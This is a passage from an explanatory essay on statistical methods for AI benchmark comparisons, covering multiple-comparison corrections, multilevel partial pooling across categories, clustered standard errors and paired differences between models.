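The same reasoning applies when a developer claims one common floor for all categories. Suppose it says that its model scores at least 60% in every category because all 20 lower ends are above 60%. If the claim is false, some category's true accuracy is below 60%, and the lower end for that category would be above 60% at most about 2.5% of the time. The 40% chance that at least one of the 20 lower ends is too high matters when the developer states a separate floor for each category.

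An evaluator can also declare the family before seeing any results. If the researchers in the cancer study had named the Karnofsky index as the primary outcome in advance, they wouldn't have needed to correct it, and Pawitan and Sjölander note that the choice wouldn't have required a good reason. Some AI papers already take this approach, such as the time-series paper *Decoupling Perception from Description*, which leaves its overall and single-variable comparisons outside its primary family.

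I think this answers most, but not all, of Perneger's objection. A declaration settles which claims the evaluator may make, but readers of a public table will make their own. The correct threshold can also depend on intentions that nobody else can check. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine a researcher who collects 100 observations and finds an effect 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. If he would have collected 100 more after a non-significant result, he was planning up to two tests, so the correct threshold was 2.18 and his result isn't significant, even though he never ran the second test.

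### Whether every difference could be zero

In 1990, Rothman argued mainly against the universal null hypothesis, which holds that every difference under study is zero. He thought correction made sense only if this hypothesis was a serious possibility, and that in real data it almost never is. Frane quotes him as writing that "no empiricist could comfortably presume that randomness underlies the variability of all observations". Rothman later contrasted studies of psychic phenomena, where scepticism might justify a correction, with studies of how drugs affect the body, where real effects are to be expected.

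Benchmarks look more like the drug studies. Two models with different training data are unlikely to have exactly the same true accuracy in law, let alone in all 20 categories. If no true gap is exactly zero, strictly speaking no declared difference can be a false positive.

But the case for correction doesn't depend on all the gaps being zero. Frane notes that two true null hypotheses raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to almost 10%. And if A and B differ by only a hundredth of a point in every category, an uncorrected test will show the worse model as significantly better in nearly 2.5% of categories. With 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40%.

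The argument is even weaker against simultaneous intervals, which don't involve a null hypothesis. Among 20 independent pointwise intervals, the chance of at least one miss is 64% whether the true gaps are zero, small or large. Zivich and colleagues agree with Rothman that the universal null may be of little use in epidemiology, but they still object to reports that give many intervals and understate their combined uncertainty.

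Rothman is right that the number of real gaps matters, because the more there are, the more the correction is likely to miss. The correction is valid however many there are.

### How many real differences correction hides

A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives and misses more real differences. Suppose the true gap between A and B in law is δ standard errors, and the test declares a winner when the observed gap exceeds *c* standard errors. The chance of detecting A's lead is

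$$\text{power} = \Phi(\delta - c)$$

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. (This ignores the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) Without correction, *c* is 1.96. For 80% power, δ − *c* must be 0.84, since 80% of the bell curve lies below that point, so δ is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80. With 200 questions per category and both models near 70%, that is a gap of 12.8 points.

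Bonferroni for 20 categories raises *c* to 3.02. The true gap is still 2.80 standard errors, so the power becomes

$$\Phi(2.80 - 3.02) = \Phi(-0.22) \approx 0.41$$

The test now has a 41% chance of detecting a gap that it would have found 80% of the time. To get back to 80%, the gap must be 3.02 + 0.84 = 3.86 standard errors. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, this takes

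$$\left(\frac{3.86}{2.80}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

times as many questions. Each category would need about 380 instead of 200, and the whole benchmark about 7,600 instead of 4,000.

When many gaps are real, Holm's method recovers some of the power lost with Bonferroni. If all 20 categories had true gaps of 12.8 points and independent errors, Holm would detect about half of the gaps, compared with 41% for Bonferroni and 80% without correction.

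Frane is not persuaded by arguments based on statistical power. Loosening the threshold always makes discoveries easier, so the same reasoning would justify testing at the 20% level. He says the proper remedy is a larger sample. If that isn't feasible, researchers should avoid firm claims until a bigger study confirms the pattern. They also don't have to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no difference.

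For some benchmarks a larger sample is easy to get, and paired differences can make up for much of the loss without new questions, as they did in Kotawala's leaderboard data. But writing 180 more expert-level physics questions is expensive, and a benchmark that draws on past competitions may run out of questions to add.

Rothman's better point is that nobody should trade one kind of error for the other without considering how common each is and how much harm it does. In the 20-category example, if ten categories have a true gap of 12.8 points and the other ten have none, Bonferroni removes about half a false winner on average but also cuts the average number of real winners found from eight to 4.1. The correction is worthwhile only if a false winner does at least eight times as much harm as a missed real one.

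Now suppose only two categories have a real gap. Bonferroni then loses about 0.8 real winners and removes about 0.9 false ones, so it is worth using if the two errors are about equally harmful. A developer comparing its new model with a much older one is probably closer to the first case, while someone comparing two versions of the same model, a week apart in training, is probably closer to the second.

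### Estimating an effect and deciding between hypotheses

These calculations assume that someone has to declare winners. Many opponents of correction think that readers of a results table usually want to know how large each gap is, and that this calls for a different kind of statistics.

Perneger traces correction to the theory of testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1920s to guide repeated decisions. His example is a factory that makes light bulbs in lots of 1,000 and tests a sample from each lot. A fixed rule, such as rejecting a lot if its sample has more than a certain number of defective bulbs, keeps the error rates low over many lots. If the factory took 20 samples from one lot and rejected the lot when any of them failed, it would throw away too many good lots. Perneger accepts that a Bonferroni correction would be right for the factory, but denies that it helps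 a scientist work out what one set of data shows.

Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, likewise treat the problem as one that arises only in hypothesis testing, which they think researchers should rarely use. Rothman wants people to read a confidence interval as a rough guide to the size and precision of an effect, paying little attention to exactly where it ends. Using the interval as a test, by checking whether it includes zero, discards most of that information.

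If model A leads by 11 points in law and the lead is significant only without correction, the best estimate of the lead is still 11 points after correction. The correction changes the answer for someone who must announce a winner, but for someone working out roughly how much better A is, it adds no information about law beyond the estimate and its standard error.

Zivich and colleagues argue that multiple comparisons are a problem for estimation too. They reanalysed a trial of HIV drugs with 1,571 participants to estimate how two-drug treatment, compared with one drug, affected the counts of two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8. The uncorrected intervals were 37.1 to 65.6 for CD4 and −38.6 to 51.9 for CD8. A Bonferroni correction, used to cover both effects together, widens them to 35.0 to 67.6 and −45.0 to 58.4.

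Correcting for two outcomes widens each interval by only 14%. Correcting for 20 categories widens each by 54%, so an analyst needs a better reason to want all the intervals to be right at once. An interest in all 20 categories isn't enough by itself. A company needs every interval to be right if it will be sued over an error in any one of 20 published figures, but it can probably tolerate one interval in 20 that misses slightly if it averages the category scores, weighted by how much work it does in each area.

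This distinction helps explain why many researchers correct their p-values and leave their intervals pointwise. They use the p-value to make a decision, where the family matters, and the interval to describe one effect. There is also a practical reason. Holm's method has no simple matching intervals, and Hemerik says the same of most multiple testing methods. Schultzberg adds that no matching intervals exist for two-sided tests with Hommel's method, a more powerful alternative to Bonferroni. Researchers who want the extra power often have to choose between reporting pointwise intervals and reporting none.

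### The same dispute in clinical trials

The same choice arises in drug trials, where more is at stake. In *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026) ask which intervals should go into documents such as the official product information that doctors consult. They work for drug regulators, pharmaceutical companies and universities, but write in a personal capacity.

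Their first example is a fictional trial of an Alzheimer's drug with three outcomes: a dementia rating, a test of thinking skills and a questionnaire about daily activities. To control the family-wise error rate, the trial tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first that isn't significant. Negative numbers favour the drug:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Per-comparison 95% interval | Adjusted 95% interval |
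|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia rating (primary) | −0.40 | −0.70 to −0.10 | −0.70 to 0.00 |
| Thinking skills | −1.30 | −2.80 to 0.20 | −∞ to 0.20 |
| Daily activities | −1.10 | −1.90 to −0.30 | −∞ to +∞ |

The drug appears to help with daily activities, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.01. But the thinking test came earlier in the order and wasn't significant, so the procedure never tests the third outcome, daily activities. The adjusted interval for that outcome therefore includes every possible number, and a doctor who saw only that interval would learn nothing about the drug's effect on daily activities.

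Asikanius and colleagues consider two ways to report such a trial. Giving only the primary result leaves out information that doctors need. The alternative is to add per-comparison intervals for the secondary outcomes, without p-values and clearly labeled as exploratory. They suggest that intervals that don't change when other outcomes are tested may serve lay readers better, even if those intervals lack proper coverage. They leave open when that loss of coverage is acceptable.

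The infinite intervals that make such a striking argument against adjustment come from testing in a fixed order. Asikanius and colleagues acknowledge that Bonferroni gives informative intervals, and that their complaint about results depending on other outcomes doesn't apply to simultaneous intervals in the same way. They object that simultaneous intervals are often too wide to be useful. For a 20-category benchmark, the extra width is a real loss, but the reader still learns something from the intervals.

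Another of their examples applies more directly to benchmarks. A fictional obesity trial tests two doses after 26 weeks and again after 52. At week 26, the second dose has an adjusted p-value of 0.061, which is not quite significant. After the week 52 results come in, the procedure allows a looser threshold, and the adjusted p-value for the same week 26 data falls to 0.046. Public leaderboards have a similar problem whenever they add a model or a category. With a correction across the whole table, a gap between two models that was significant in March may not be in April, even though the data for both models are the same. Pointwise intervals for existing results would not change.

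### What carries over to benchmarks

Rules can settle the dispute for trials, but mostly not for benchmarks. Pawitan and Sjölander describe US guidance under which companies should set out any adjustment in the analysis plan or explain why they don't need one. Since 2007, companies seeking US approval have also had to register their trials at the start, which makes it harder to add unplanned analyses later. A trial therefore usually has a declared primary outcome and ends in a decision on whether to approve the drug. Most benchmarks have neither, so a developer can look at all 20 categories, pick the three in which its model did best and put them in the announcement.

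That makes the same pointwise intervals safer in a trial report than in a benchmark report. A doctor who reads an exploratory interval for daily activities knows that the drug has already passed a controlled test on its primary outcome, but a benchmark reader usually has no such assurance. Frane calculates that if a drug could win approval on any one of five independent outcomes, an ineffective drug would have about a 23% chance of approval without correction. A developer that can advertise a win in any of 20 categories similarly has 20 chances to get one by luck.

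Benchmark tests are often easy to repeat. Pawitan and Sjölander argue that much of science manages without strict correction because researchers treat a discovery as provisional until another study confirms it. An evaluator who finds that one model has a surprising lead in law can write 200 new legal questions and test both models again within days, while repeating a drug trial might take years. The second test makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction. It only helps if someone runs it before the first result spreads, and Pawitan and Sjölander doubt that the public has the patience to treat findings as provisional.

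Perneger does think correction makes sense in some cases, such as when researchers repeat the same test in many age or income groups without a prior reason to expect the result to differ between them. A table that compares the same two models in 20 categories often closely resembles this case. Even then, he would prefer authors to describe what they did and let readers judge.

He recommends Bayesian methods for combining the data with prior beliefs. Rothman also considers a Bayesian approach more defensible than a traditional correction, because it can account for the prior plausibility of each effect, whereas the Bonferroni correction depends only on the number of comparisons.

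## The case for estimating all categories in one model

Perneger and Rothman recommended Bayesian methods only in general terms. Gelman, Hill and Yajima worked out a specific version in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009). Like Rothman, they doubt that real differences are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size.

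They attribute these mistakes to analysing each category as if the others told us nothing about it. They recommend a multilevel model, which moves the noisy estimates towards the overall average instead of widening the intervals around them.

### How partial pooling works

Suppose models A and B answer the same questions in 20 categories. Write *y*ⱼ for the observed gap in category *j* and θⱼ for the true gap. The model has two levels:

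$$y_j \sim N(\theta_j, SE_j^2) \qquad\qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, t^2)$$

The first level is the usual assumption that an observed gap equals the true gap plus chance error. The second adds that the true gaps themselves follow a bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation *t*. If *t* were zero, A's lead would be the same in every category and the overall average would be the best estimate for each of them. If *t* were enormous, the other categories would say nothing about law. Partial pooling covers the cases in between. The estimate for each category is

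$$\hat\theta_j = \mu + w_j(y_j - \mu), \qquad w_j = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + SE_j^2}$$

and its 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × SE × √*w*. The weight *w* is the share of the category's departure from the average that survives.

Suppose A leads B by 8 points in law, with a standard error of 3.1 points. (This is roughly the standard error for paired differences on 200 questions if the correlation between the models' answers is a little over one half.) A's average lead over all categories is 1 point, and *t* is 2. The weight is 4/(4 + 9.61), or 0.29, so the estimated lead in law is 1 + 0.29 × 7, or about 3.1 points. The pooled interval runs from −0.2 to 6.4, the ordinary interval from 1.9 to 14.1, and the Bonferroni interval for 20 categories from −1.4 to 17.4. The pooled and Bonferroni intervals both include zero, so A's lead is uncertain under either method, but the pooled interval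 is about a third as wide and excludes a lead of 10 points.

The result depends heavily on *t*:

| True spread between categories (*t*) | Weight on the law data | Estimated lead in law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.1 |
| 2 points | 0.29 | 3.1 | −0.2 to 6.4 |
| 4 points | 0.62 | 5.4 | 0.6 to 10.2 |
| 6 points | 0.79 | 6.5 | 1.1 to 11.9 |
| No pooling | 1 | 8.0 | 1.9 to 14.1 |

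The interval in the top row excludes zero only because the formula treats the average lead of 1 point as known exactly. If the formula allowed for the uncertainty in an average of 20 categories, that interval would include zero, and the interval for *t* = 2 would widen slightly, to between −0.4 and 6.5.

An analyst estimates *t* from how much more the observed gaps vary than they would by chance alone. If the 20 gaps have a variance of 13.6 and chance accounts for 9.6 (3.1²), the remaining 4 is an estimate of *t*².

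Gelman and colleagues also show how pooling affects comparisons between categories, such as whether A's lead is larger in law than in physics. If the standard errors are equal, pooling shrinks the estimated difference by a factor of *w* but its uncertainty by only √*w*, so the ratio of the difference to its uncertainty also shrinks by a factor of √*w*. With *t* = 2, a raw difference must be 3.6 standard errors from zero before the pooled interval excludes zero. Bonferroni would require almost exactly the same distance when comparing all 190 pairs of categories. With *t* = 6, the requirement drops to 2.2 standard errors.

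The strictness therefore depends on the ratio of noise to real variation, and the number of comparisons doesn't enter the formula. This answers much of Perneger's complaint about families. Adding 30 more categories would make the estimates of μ and *t* more precise but wouldn't automatically make the law result less certain.

### What happened in the infant-health study

Gelman and colleagues illustrate the method with the Infant Health and Development Program, an experiment that gave premature and underweight babies home visits and intensive child care. The question was whether the programme raised children's test scores at each of its eight sites. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero at seven sites. The effect remained significant at five sites after a Bonferroni correction, and at six with a method that controls the false discovery rate.

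The multilevel model moved the eight site estimates towards the overall effect, most strongly where a site's data were noisy. When the researchers kept only a random 30 of one site's 138 children, its estimate moved much further towards the average. In a version that also separated lighter from heavier babies, none of the multilevel intervals came close to zero. The Bonferroni intervals were typically at least twice as wide, and four of them included zero.

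Pooling increased the number of clear results because the estimates moved towards an average effect that was well above zero. The same would happen if a new model were compared with a much older one. Suppose the new model leads by 10 points on average, with *t* still 2, but by only 4 points in law. The ordinary interval for law is −2.1 to 10.1. The pooled interval is 4.9 to 11.5, which is a clear win, but most of the evidence for it comes from the other 19 categories. Using that evidence is sensible if law resembles those categories, though a law firm might reasonably want to know how little of it came from law.

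Gelman and colleagues estimated error rates with simulations based on a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college entrance test, in eight schools, giving 28 pairs to compare. When true effects varied little between schools, uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 runs, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. Of the significant differences, 63% of the uncorrected ones had the right sign, compared with 89% of the multilevel ones.

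However, pooling also reduced the share of all comparisons that were both significant and in the right direction, from about 4% to less than half a percent. When the effects varied twice as much, the share fell from about 10% to 3%. According to the paper's introduction, pooling doesn't reduce the power to find true differences in the way many traditional corrections do, but these figures show a considerable loss compared with no correction. The conditions were also favourable to pooling, because the simulated effects followed the same bell curve that the model assumes.

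Pooling does better when real differences are large. For average mathematics scores in the US states, the multilevel model separated more pairs of states than the official analysis, which controlled the false discovery rate. But part of that gain may come from a looser threshold. The researchers counted a pair as different when 95% of their simulated values put one state ahead, which corresponds to about 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

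### HiBayES and the NIST report

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilevel framework for AI evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In this framework, individual benchmarks sit within domains such as coding and reasoning, and domains sit within AI models. Each level draws its values from a distribution set by the level above, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. In comparing this approach with conventional statistics, the paper states that multiple comparisons need no adjustment because a single model estimates all the parameters together.

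A multilevel model corrects for multiple comparisons by shrinking the category estimates toward each other, and the strength of that shrinkage depends on *t*. Estimating the effects simultaneously is not enough. An ordinary regression also does this for 20 categories, but it has no second level to pull the estimates together, so it gives 20 uncorrected intervals.

One of their examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Conventional tests favoured GPT-4o on DS-1000 (data-science coding) and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) by more than five standard errors. The multilevel model reached the same conclusions, and a Bonferroni correction would too. The example has too many questions per benchmark to show whether pooling protects against false winners.

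Luettgau and colleagues also report that their intervals are wider than the usual error bars and attribute the extra width to pooling, but they compare 95% intervals with bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. The ordinary 95% interval is about 5.5 points wide, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. On DS-1000, both kinds are about 6 points wide. Pooling changed the widths very little, as the formula predicts when standard errors are small compared with the spread.

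The framework should matter more for expensive tests of AI agents, where evaluators can afford few attempts. A third example uses ten attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Most tasks had success rates near zero or 100%, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted the results better than one that didn't. All three examples use real AI models whose true accuracies are unknown, so they can't show how often the intervals contain the true values.

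Keller and colleagues at NIST use generalized linear mixed models, which pool information across questions by giving each question its own difficulty and treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. They tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

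For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave the narrowest intervals, simple averages gave the widest, and averages over repeated attempts fell in between. All three gave similar accuracy estimates. NIST says the mixed model must be well specified, since it relies on more assumptions about the data. Narrower intervals make each score more precise, but they don't by themselves lower the chance that one of 20 intervals is wrong.

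The report's breakdown of variance helps with category scores. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but their success varied more between questions. If an evaluator asks each question several times, the table task therefore has the larger standard error for a given number of questions, and a multilevel model should move its score further towards the average.

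### Whether categories are alike

Partial pooling requires the categories to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the analyst has no reason to expect a higher value in one than in another. This was plausible for the eight sites in the infant-health study, which ran the same programme and measured the same outcome. Law, physics and coding are less obviously alike. If the analyst knows that a developer trained model A mainly on code, they expect its lead to be larger in coding, and pulling that lead towards the average ignores this knowledge.

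The assumption is more plausible for gaps between models' scores than for the scores themselves. NIST found that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were harder for the tested models than physics or biology questions. Pooling the three scores without allowing for this would tend to make every model look too good at chemistry. If chemistry is about equally hard for models A and B, its difficulty mostly cancels out of the gap between their scores.

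Gelman and colleagues accept that outcomes from very different areas need a more careful model. They recommend adding predictors, so that each estimate moves towards the value expected for similar categories instead of one common average. When they extended the infant-health analysis to eight cognitive tests, they let the average effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether the test measured verbal skill. A benchmark analyst could use the amount of code or calculation in each category as predictors.

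Another remedy is to pool only within groups. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between subdomains of the same domain and keeps the domains independent. An analyst can also use cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, to help decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of AI help with laboratory work, fitted models with and without pooling across its five tasks and chose a pooled one this way. But cross-validation measures prediction over the whole dataset, so a pooled model can score best even if its estimate for one unusual category is badly wrong.

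Gelman and colleagues add that traditional corrections treat all comparisons symmetrically. Bonferroni does divide its error allowance equally among comparisons, but its guarantee holds however much the categories differ, whereas a wrong assumption about the categories biases the pooled estimates. The guarantee also doesn't require independent tests, contrary to what Gelman and colleagues write.

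### Which categories the intervals miss

In the law example with *t* = 2, if A's true lead in law is 8 points, the pooled estimate would average 3.1 over repeated tests, and the 95% interval would contain the true lead only about 4% of the time. This coverage would be about 70% for a true lead of 5 points and almost 100% for a category exactly at the average. Coverage averages 95% if true leads follow the assumed bell curve, under which a lead of 8 points is very rare.

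Twenty pointwise intervals also produce one miss on average, but the miss is equally likely to fall in any category. Partial pooling concentrates the misses in the unusual categories, which are often the ones readers most want to know about.

Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, measured this effect in a simulation based on radon levels in Minnesota homes. Coverage of the pooled 95% intervals ranged from about 91% in counties far from the average to 98% in counties near it. The distortion was milder than in the law example, but no county was as extreme relative to the assumed spread.

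Even average coverage can fall below 95% if the true values don't follow a bell curve. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, proved that it can drop as low as 74% when the pooling is very strong. Their rule of thumb is that the shortfall stays below five percentage points if the weight on a category's own data is at least 0.3. The law example, at 0.29, is just below that threshold. The paper's wider intervals keep 95% coverage on average whatever the shape of the distribution, but the guarantee is for large numbers of groups, and the simulations used 100 to 500.

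The point estimates are more robust. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the pooled estimates have a lower average squared error than the raw ones even if the true values aren't random draws from any distribution. Pooling therefore suits a company that cares about its total error over all categories, but someone who needs an accurate estimate for one unusual category may do better with the raw score.

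Yu and Hoff found a way to borrow information across categories while keeping 95% coverage for each one. Their intervals divide the 5% error allowance unequally between the two sides, using data from the other groups to decide which side gets more. In the radon data, the new intervals were narrower in 77 of 82 counties. Many of those counties had only a handful of homes, so the gain would be smaller for a benchmark with 200 questions per category. Armstrong and colleagues cite a result that 95% intervals with guaranteed coverage for each category can be at most 15% shorter, on average, than ordinary ones. They add that shrinkage can't substantially shorten simultaneous intervals either. An evaluator who has promised that all 20 intervals are right therefore gains little from pooling.

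### Estimating the spread from few categories

The results depend heavily on *t*, which may be hard to estimate from 20 categories. If the true spread is 2 points and every standard error is 3.1, the simple subtraction method has about an 18% chance of estimating *t* as zero, which happens when the observed gaps vary no more than chance predicts. The model then estimates the same lead for A in every category. There is also about a 10% chance that the estimate of *t* exceeds 3.1 points. Dividing the 20 categories into four groups of five, so that the categories within each group are more alike, leaves even less data for estimating the spread within a group.

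In the SAT coaching data, the single best-fitting value of *t* was zero. A full Bayesian analysis instead averages over all plausible values. It reduced the estimate for the school with the largest raw effect from 28 points, with a standard error of 15, to 11. *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* (Chung, Gelman and colleagues, 2015) recommends a prior or a penalty that keeps estimates of the spread away from degenerate values such as zero when there are few groups.

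The prior for *t* then becomes influential. In the examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives 95% probability to spreads below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 4 percentage points for scores near 70%. Claude's coding and reasoning scores were 37 points apart, and thousands of answers outweighed the prior. Answers to only 20 questions per category might not. Even at a spread of 4 points, such a category's own score would get a weight of only 0.13. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favours a default prior ten times as wide.

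Gelman explains in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) that Bayesian intervals have the right error rates on average if the prior matches the real distribution of effects, but can go wrong if it doesn't. A reply, *"The" multiple comparisons problem* (2016), distinguishes an analyst who wants sensible beliefs about many quantities from one who must publish findings that lead other people to sensible beliefs. A careful multilevel model may be enough for the first analyst. Benchmark reports fall under the second case, and the developer who reports the results may also have chosen the prior, the predictors and the grouping of categories.

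## How shared difficulty and shared questions change the answer

The 64% chance of at least one miss among 20 intervals assumes that errors in different categories are independent, but benchmark results often look far from independent. Arawjo, for example, warns that Bonferroni is too conservative when comparisons share questions. However, people use "dependence" to mean three different things.

A model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, which makes an interval that treats questions as independent too narrow. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the estimated gap between them more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The errors of two comparisons can also be correlated because they share a model, questions, a prompt or a judge. Only this last correlation affects how large a correction for multiple comparisons needs to be.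 The first two effects change the standard error, which an analyst has to get right before making that correction.

### Questions that come in clusters

The usual standard error formula treats every question as an independent draw. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions, but they fall into only 588 clusters of related questions. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions about that passage wrong, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new passage.

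Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that adds a term for this:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here *s*ᵢ,꜀ is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of questions. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the formula multiplies their differences from the average. The product is positive if the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both. When scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. Each cluster counts as a single question if the scores within it are always identical.

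Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns of this table follow from the ratios:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE | Equivalent number of independent questions | Real coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 70% |
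| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 93% |

Statisticians call the square of this ratio the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of questions needed for a given precision. For clusters of equal size it is

$$DE = 1 + (m - 1) \times ICC$$

where *m* is the number of questions per cluster and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how strongly scores in the same cluster move together. MGSM has ten questions per cluster, because each cluster is one problem in ten languages. Its design effect of 3.5 implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.28. Big clusters can therefore do a lot of damage even when the correlation is modest.

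How much clustering increases the standard error varies between benchmarks. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the size of the clusters and how strongly scores within them were correlated.

A correction for multiple comparisons cannot make up for a standard error that is too small. Suppose each of 20 categories has 200 questions, five on each of 40 passages, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the standard error for a score of 70% is 4.8 points instead of 3.2. A 95% interval that ignores the passages misses the true accuracy 19% of the time, and a table of 20 such intervals contains nearly four misses on average instead of one. If the analyst applies Bonferroni but still ignores the passages, the chance of at least one miss is about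 57%, when it should be at most 5%.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster, so asking 200 questions ten times each does not produce 2,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the ten answers to each question and computing the standard error from the 200 averages.

### Two models that find the same questions hard

How much precision a paired difference adds depends on how closely the two models' results agree from question to question. Its standard error is

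$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With *r* = 0 this is the formula for unpaired scores.

For two models that both score about 70% on 200 law questions, the correlation matters as much as the choice of correction:

| Correlation between the models' answers | SE of the gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Bonferroni interval for 20 categories |
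|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 | ±13.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 points | ±7.5 | ±11.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | ±6.4 | ±9.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 | ±7.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 | ±4.4 |

A correlation of about 0.5 is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is close to that of a single score, which the formula gives when *r* is 0.5. When a report prints only separate error bars, readers can therefore use the standard error of one score as a rough estimate of the standard error of the gap. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that grade answers for correctness, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters.

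Individual pairs of models can be far from the rule. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the third- and fourth-ranked models are 0.10 points apart. One was right and the other wrong on only 52 of the 12,032 questions, so the standard error of their gap is 0.06 points. The sixth- and seventh-ranked models are 0.08 points apart, but they differed in this way on 2,888 questions, so the standard error is 0.45 points.

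Pairing removes only the noise that comes from the choice of questions, because the randomness in the answers is independent between models. In Wang's example, the models solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, the gap between two models has to be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and so does averaging many attempts without pairing. With both, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough.

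An unpaired analysis of paired data gives confidence intervals that are too wide when the paired scores are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the unpaired interval extends 2.77 true standard errors to each side, where 1.96 would be enough. The chance of a false positive is then about 0.6% per category, and the chance of at least one across 20 independent categories is about 11%, compared with 64% for paired tests. An evaluator who switches to paired differences gains precision but loses this unintended protection against false positives, and so has more reason to apply an explicit correction.

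The gain from pairing also depends on whether the statistical model includes a term for each question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a multilevel model to the MMLU-Pro results of six language models, with a term for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a gap between two language models was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple paired differences. In those data, pairing did not change how many results were significant before correction.

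Some benchmarks need adjustments for both pairing and clustering. In Miller's fictional comparison of Galleon and Dreadnought, Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on MGSM. If the analyst pairs the answers but ignores the clusters, the standard error is about 1.0 point and the lead looks clearly significant. Accounting for the clusters raises the standard error to 1.7 points, which puts the lead only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

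### Whether subjects are clusters

A cluster of questions affects a comparison between two models only if the differences between their scores are correlated within the cluster. A passage that is equally hard for models A and B lowers both scores by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. Miller therefore gives a version of the clustered formula that uses the difference on each question instead of the scores.

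Kotawala applied the same idea to the ten leading models in his MMLU-Pro data, treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The median intra-cluster correlation of the gaps was only 0.001. But with an average of 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of nearly 2. He then counted how many of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were unresolved by his 80% standard:

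| How the questions are grouped | Unresolved gaps out of nine |
|---|---|
| No clusters | 4 |
| 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| Four groups by difficulty | 9 |

Grouping questions by subject leaves two more gaps between models unresolved. The fourth-ranked model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, and resolving that lead takes 13,621 questions with grouping, up from 433 without it. The fifth leads the sixth by 1.9 points, and the number of questions needed rises from 5,787 to 39,009. The 6.6-point lead is about 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero and would still pass an ordinary significance test, but the 1.9-point lead, at about 1.6, would not.

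Kotawala made several checks. With random groups, the count stayed at four, as it should. It was five or six when any one subject was left out, and also in almost all of 1,000 resamplings of the subjects. These checks are good evidence that the gaps vary from subject to subject, but they don't show whether the standard error should include that variation.

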